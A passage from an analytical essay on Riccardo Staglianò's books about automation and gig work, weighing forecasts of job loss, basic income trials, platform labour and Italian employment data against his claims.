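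A robot tax would need a definition of a robot, though. A tax on each ticket machine at Termini would be easy to collect, but Staglianò also counts the railway's phone app as a machine, and Trenitalia could escape the tax by moving passengers to their phones. Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, describes a newer idea, an automation dividend, which would tax part of the productivity gains from AI and use the money to support displaced workers. The dividend wouldn't require a definition of a robot, but a company might still record its gains in another country, as Airbnb did with its fees.

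Staglianò's remark about who pays is still fairly apt. Elon Musk now argues for a government-funded "Universal High Income", according to Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that people own a share of the productivity AI creates, which might cost AI companies something.

OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million given away in one American basic income trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The participants lived in Illinois and Texas, in households with an average income of $29,000, and 58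 per cent had a job at the start, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research.

The first version of the paper, from July 2024, reported that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group. Most recipients kept working, but their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower and their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but Futurism reports that these benefits faded in the second and third.

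These results show how poor people behave when they get extra money for a while and jobs are available. Staglianò fears a society without jobs, where it would hardly matter if people chose to work less. That society would need to know whether people can live well for decades without work, which a three-year trial can't test. The trial also didn't require anyone to raise taxes. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, and the government would have to raise that money while the wages it now taxes were shrinking. A thousand recipients spread over two states are also too few to affect prices or wages, whereas a national scheme probably would.

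### From vanished jobs to odd jobs

In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò turned from jobs that disappear to jobs that pay badly. This helps him answer the objection about full employment in the United States, since many people can be poor even in a country with work for everyone.

In a later essay, *Piattaforme di lavoro (e di lotta)*, Staglianò (2024) connects these jobs to the unpaid work of Facebook's users. He writes that after the dot-com crash of 2000, companies built cheap websites where the users did the work, and sold advertising around their chatter. After the financial crisis of 2008, people needed cash, so new platforms began charging for things that friends used to do as favours, such as a lift to the airport or help with painting a room.

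Staglianò's main example is Uber. The driver supplies the car, fuel, insurance and labour, and bears the loss if no passengers come. Uber supplies the app and the publicity and takes 25 per cent of each fare. Passengers supervise drivers by rating them, and a driver whose average drops below 4.7 out of 5 can lose access to the app. Staglianò points out that this supervision used to be a white-collar job done by a salaried manager, and that customers now do it for free.

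He also reports that only 4 per cent of Uber's drivers are still driving for it after a year, and concludes that they don't much like it. Some may have driven for it just to get by until they found something better.

Codeluppi (2018), in *Lavoretti. Perché la share economy ci rende più poveri*, accepts Staglianò's view that platforms are making Western populations poorer. He adds that platforms are convenient and cheap for each consumer but will do enormous damage to society in the long run. Lanier makes much the same complaint about free music.

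In *Al posto tuo* machines make workers unnecessary, while in *Lavoretti* companies keep wanting more of them. Both can be true if people who lose better jobs compete for odd jobs and push the pay down. Staglianò allowed for this in the first book, in a passage Ciccarelli quotes, where he wrote that automation lowers office workers' wages at best and takes their jobs at worst. But *Lavoretti* also blames politics, going back to Ronald Reagan's defeat of the air traffic controllers and Margaret Thatcher's fight with the unions. Low pay is weaker evidence about the effects of machines if much of it comes from weak unions and loose contracts.

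It also calls for different remedies. In the 2024 essay Staglianò reviews the court rulings, starting with a London tribunal's 2016 decision that two Uber drivers were not really self-employed. Britain's Supreme Court upheld it five years later. In Italy, a 2019 law was due to give delivery riders the protections of employees from November 2020 unless unions and employers agreed a national contract first. A month before the deadline, the delivery companies signed one with Ugl, a right-wing union that Staglianò considers a front for the employers. He welcomed the European Union's later plan to treat most platform workers as employees, but he doubts that this is the only answer, because several riders he knows like deciding when to open and close the app.

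## Employment forecasts and the debate in Italy

Staglianò claims that machines destroy more jobs than they create, and he supports this with a chart and a handful of forecasts.

### The Great Decoupling

*Guardare "dentro" il lavoro* quotes a passage from page 69 in which Staglianò describes a chart of productivity and employment. He writes that the two lines ran almost parallel until around the start of the 2000s. Then productivity kept rising, while employment slowed and became nearly flat. He calls this the Great Decoupling, and says that technology keeps making the remaining workers more efficient but their number doesn't grow. The year 2000 is also the first of the ten numbers in the slides for his talk.

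The name comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two MIT researchers who used it to describe the United States. They are more optimistic than Staglianò about technology. Costa (2024), in *Il lavoro nella transizione digitale e robotica*, cites them for the view that machines can complement people and improve their work. Costa places Staglianò on the opposing side with Martin Ford, an American writer who warns that automation could destroy vast numbers of jobs.

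The chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Productivity is output per hour of work and employment is a number of people, so the two need not grow at the same rate. In the United States they happened to do so for about half a century, while the baby boomers reached working age and women took paid jobs in large numbers. Both changes were mostly over by 2000, so employment growth would have slowed even without the web.

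The timing is also a problem for Staglianò's explanation. If hours per worker stay the same, employment growth roughly equals output growth minus productivity growth. If output grows by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 2 per cent, employment also grows by 2 per cent, and the lines for productivity and employment run parallel. If output growth drops to 1.5 per cent and productivity growth to 1.3 per cent, employment grows by only 0.2 per cent, and the lines diverge even though productivity is rising more slowly than before. Something like this happened in the United States after about 2005. Staglianò's explanation fits the first few years of the century better, when productivity was growing fast and jobs were scarce.

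### What the forecasts measured

The best-known number in the slides is 47 per cent, which Staglianò shows without a source. It matches the share of American jobs that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University rated at high risk in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needs. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and counted those above 70 per cent as high-risk.

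The result measures how exposed jobs are to automation. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs within perhaps a decade or two, but they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, the price of the machines, the law and what customers will accept. They also did not count new jobs.

Staglianò's figure of 15 million jobs is much the same estimate as Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, made for Britain. Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, gave it in a speech to trade unionists in November 2015. It was nearly half of the roughly 31 million people in work in Britain. The Bank adapted Frey and Osborne's method, multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it, and added up the results. An occupation with 100,000 workers and a probability of 60 per cent therefore adds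 60,000 jobs to Haldane's total, though it would add nothing to the 47 per cent. Both figures depend on Frey and Osborne's method, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, did make a forecast. For *The Future of Jobs* (2016) it asked personnel chiefs at 371 large companies what they expected in 15 economies by 2020. It arrived at 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million gained, and Staglianò's 5 million is the difference. Those economies had nearly 1.9 billion workers, so the Forum was predicting a net loss of under 0.3 per cent, from all causes and not only from machines. This is a tiny number to put beside 47 per cent. (Staglianò credits his next figure, 7 million jobs by 2025, to the consultancy McKinsey without naming a study. Since 7 million is also the Forum's gross loss, he may have mixed them up.)

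The pandemic makes it impossible to check the prediction fairly against 2020, but the Forum's later forecasts don't inspire much confidence. In 2018 it expected a net gain of 58 million jobs. In 2023 it expected a net loss of 14 million, a figure that Orecchio (2024) reported to Italian trade unionists in *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, studiare ci salverà*. In 2025 it expected a gain of 78 million.

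A few months after *Al posto tuo* came out, the OECD published a much lower estimate of exposure to automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put 9 per cent of jobs at high risk across 21 countries, with 9 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in Italy. They used the same 70 per cent threshold as Frey and Osborne but looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing, because people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, which puts all of them at high risk. In the OECD's survey data, only about a quarter of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

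Neither the 9 per cent figure nor the 47 per cent figure is a forecast. The 9 per cent figure is the better guide to what machines could do in 2016, but Arntz and her colleagues treated dealing with people as protection against automation. That assumption has weakened now that software can hold a conversation.

Staglianò's tenth number is the share of workers employed by companies founded after 2000, which he gives as 0.5 per cent. If he means the United States, this is wrong, because firms no more than five years old employ roughly a tenth of private-sector workers there. He was probably thinking of a finding by Frey and Thor Berger that 0.5 per cent of American workers had jobs in *industries* that did not exist in 2000. The corrected figure still supports his argument a little, because it suggests that new technology creates few new kinds of business. But a growing country can also add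 jobs in existing occupations, such as nursing and cooking.

He closed the talk with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In 1950 Wiener wrote that it was perfectly clear automation would cause unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s seem a joke. American unemployment was about 5 per cent in 1970.

### Full employment and bad jobs

Audiences put a simpler objection to Staglianò, that a country with full employment can't be losing its jobs to machines. *Lavoretti* works as a reply because it deals with the quality of those jobs. In its prologue, Staglianò describes Uber drivers who count as employed but sleep in car parks near San Francisco airport to be first in line for the good fares.

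Staglianò could have answered the objection about the number of jobs better in 2016 than he could now. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and in 2016 only about 78 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job, compared with more than 81 per cent in 2000. By 2025 the share was back above 80 per cent, payrolls had grown from about 144 million to more than 158 million, and unemployment was a little over 4 per cent. The objection is therefore stronger now, and the flat stretch in Staglianò's chart looks more like the result of two recessions and a slow recovery.

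Employment also rose in Italy, from a little over 22 million people in 2016 to about 24 million in 2025, while the unemployment rate fell from nearly 12 per cent to about 6 per cent.

*Italia 2030. Il lavoro* reports that over twenty years the employment rate rose from 40 to 60 per cent among people aged 50 to 64 and fell from 70 to 60 per cent among those aged 25 to 34. Later retirement explains much of the rise among older people. The fall among the young looks a bit like what the union official described at Termini, where clerks retired and nobody replaced them. But the rate among the young partly recovered after the pandemic, just as AI was spreading, which is hard to explain if machines were keeping them out of work.

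Many of the new jobs are poor ones. Cesare Damiano, a former labour minister, told Business24 (2025) that more people were in work, but in worse jobs. He said work had shifted from industry to restaurants, shops, cleaning and logistics, where pay is lower and hours are irregular. Brancati and Carboni, in *Verso la piena sottoccupazione*, argue that underemployment, meaning jobs that use too little of people's time or too few of their skills, has grown in Italy since the start of the century.

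Pescarolo describes a similar shift across Europe and the United States, where employment has grown slowly since 2000 despite the 2008 crisis. Mid-skill factory and office jobs declined. The number of managers and professionals rose a little, but most of the jobs that replaced those lost were in services that have to be near their customers, such as supermarkets, hotels, restaurants and personal care.

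This evidence shows that services still had room for displaced workers, contrary to what Staglianò says in the prologue. But it supports his claim that automation lowers office workers' wages at best, since moving from an office to a restaurant usually means a pay cut.

Machines are only one possible cause of low pay, and in Italy probably not the main one. According to *Italia 2030*, real pay there hardly moved between 1990 and 2020, so the stagnation began before most Italians had heard of the web. Spolverato (2026), in *Le sei sfide per il mercato del lavoro italiano nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, adds that productivity is stagnant and that firms can't find the skilled workers they want. Staglianò expected American developments to reach Italy after a delay, but the Great Decoupling has not arrived. Italy has nearly the opposite, with stagnant productivity and rising employment.

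### Young workers and AI

The strongest recent evidence for Staglianò's argument concerns people at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson (now at Stanford), Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount.

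An employer that wants fewer junior staff can stop hiring them without laying anyone off, so the effect appears among newcomers years before it appears in national totals. The 19 per cent gap is not an unemployment rate, because some of these young people will have found other jobs. Part of the gap may also have causes other than AI. Software companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

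In Italy the research is more about working conditions than lost jobs. Como (2025), a researcher at the CGIL's foundation, found that journalism and publishing had only begun experimenting with AI. She warned that large staff cuts could come soon, and already saw signs that work was speeding up and some professions were losing value.

Como then turned to factories in *L'Intelligenza Artificiale e l'organizzazione del lavoro nelle fabbriche digitali* (2026), for which she held focus groups with about thirty delegates of Fiom, the CGIL's metalworkers' union, at six large plants, including the Electrolux factory at Susegana and the Fincantieri shipyard in Palermo. She describes "hyper-Taylorism", in which digital systems split work into ever smaller pieces, speed it up and monitor the people doing it. Union delegates know their factories well, but they are hardly a neutral sample, and thirty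 people are too few to estimate how many jobs are disappearing. Como treats job losses as a future risk.

Orecchio reports a forecast from an observatory at the Politecnico di Milano that AI could replace 3.8 million Italian jobs within ten years. The observatory compared that figure with a projected shortage of 5.6 million workers by 2033 as the population ages. Some automation may therefore be welcome, provided the machines can do the jobs that people leave.

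### How the book reached Italian readers

Staglianò writes in the prologue that politicians and trade unionists everywhere should be dealing constantly with the loss of jobs to the web and robots. On 7 June 2016 he presented the book in Florence, at the headquarters of Tuscany's regional government. IRPET listed the region's president, Enrico Rossi, to close the event. Andrea Bonaccorsi, a professor of economic and management engineering at Pisa, was there to respond.

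Later that year he spoke at the Festival della Mente, whose theme was space. The title of his talk, "That place is gone", plays on the Italian word *posto*, which means both "place" and "job". The festival's summary includes questions about when readers last bought a train ticket at a counter, bought a CD in a shop or went into a bank. According to the summary, people each gain some convenience by giving up these habits, and collectively they eliminate the jobs of those who served them.

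Italians had reason to listen in 2016, when about 38 per cent of the young people in the labour force were out of work. Most Italians under 25 were studying and not looking for a job, so this was about one in ten of the whole age group. By 2025 the youth unemployment rate had fallen to around 20 per cent. In the review, Ciccarelli complains of the vouchers that employers used to pay for casual work, and of the insecure contracts that followed the Jobs Act, the labour reform of Matteo Renzi's government. In *Lavoretti*, Staglianò asks whether Italy, whose constitution calls it a republic founded on work, is ready to be one founded on odd jobs.

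The book also reached young activists. Noi Restiamo ("We're staying"), a campaign against the pressure on young Italians to emigrate, published a booklet by Centazzo, De Martin and colleagues in January 2017. Its introduction recommends *Al posto tuo* as a journalistic survey of jobs at risk. The activists share Staglianò's suspicion that this time new jobs may not replace the old ones, and ask who would buy the goods if fewer people earned a wage. But they put more of the blame for inequality on the political turn of the late 1970s, and see automation as one of the weapons employers used.

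### Ciccarelli, Gosetti and Casilli

Ciccarelli made a similar complaint in March 2016. Besides doubting the forecasts, he distinguishes between jobs, which come with a wage and a contract, and work, which is what people do. He argues that work continues even when jobs vanish, because there are people behind the robots and behind the ratings on every platform, but that society no longer values waged work. His Italian example is the 2015 world's fair in Milan, for which the organisers and the main unions agreed on using 18,500 unpaid volunteers.

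Employers can get unpaid work without robots, so the example supports Ciccarelli's view that employers' power matters more than machines. It is less clear how far he and Staglianò disagree. Staglianò also writes about unpaid work, and his remark that, at best, wages will fall already allows for a future in which people work for less. Ciccarelli's stronger point is about the cause of low pay. If he is right, Italian pay would still be low even if the government kept all robots out of the country.

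Gosetti's essay, two years later, is friendlier. He describes one camp that predicts the end of work and another that expects things to go as they always have, and he won't join either until there are reliable data. He prefers to treat technology as an "organisational variable", meaning that its effects depend on how a company uses it and on who has the power to decide. For example, a scanner that tells a warehouse worker where to find a box can save her some walking, but the company can also use it to time her every step. Gosetti therefore wants researchers to study the quality of work as well as the number of jobs, and Como's focus groups are close to what he had in mind.

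This approach suits factories better than ticket offices, because how a railway organises its counters matters a great deal to the clerks who remain but not to people it never hired. But Gosetti and Staglianò agree on the main point, that people can still decide how the technology is used. In the slides, Staglianò puts it as "serve la politica" (politics is needed).

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at Télécom Paris, goes much further. In a September 2020 interview with Ciccarelli for *il manifesto*, which was not about Staglianò, he called the replacement of people by robots a lie. He said this prophecy never comes true but has been used to threaten workers since the nineteenth century. In his book *Schiavi del clic*, which he reissued in the United States in 2025 as *Waiting for Robots*, he argues that artificial intelligence runs on human labour that companies keep out of sight. This labour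 consists of the more visible work of riders and drivers, piecework for a few cents, such as labelling the examples that software learns from, and the data that everyone produces for free by using a platform.

Much of this is true. Watson for Oncology, which had a couple of dozen doctors typing in recommendations, would fit Casilli's argument. Chatbots still depend on this kind of labour. Dini (2026) describes "ghost workers" in Africa, Asia and Latin America who help to train them for very low pay, with few protections, and who sometimes have to look at traumatic material.

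But hidden labour and replacement can occur together. People label an X-ray once, and a program that learns from their labels can read X-rays in every hospital that buys it. The labelling creates work in another country, but possibly far less than the program removes. Staglianò's example of Google Translate is similar, since the software learned from pages that professional translators had already written. Casilli's claim that the prophecy never comes true was also easier to defend in 2020 than it is now, when software can do many tasks that take a skilled person hours.

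In *Piattaforme di lavoro (e di lotta)*, Staglianò quotes the head of CrowdFlower, a company that sold this kind of piecework, telling a conference that the internet let employers find someone, pay them a small sum and get rid of them when they were no longer needed. He also warns that platforms could soon supply doctors, lawyers and journalists. If an Italian academic asks too much for an article on platform capitalism, he writes, an equally qualified Albanian with good Italian may do it for less. In this example, the academic competes with another person rather than with AI. The essay appeared in 2024, but it refers to a European proposal of December 2021 as "last December", so he must have written it in 2022, most likely before ChatGPT came out that November.
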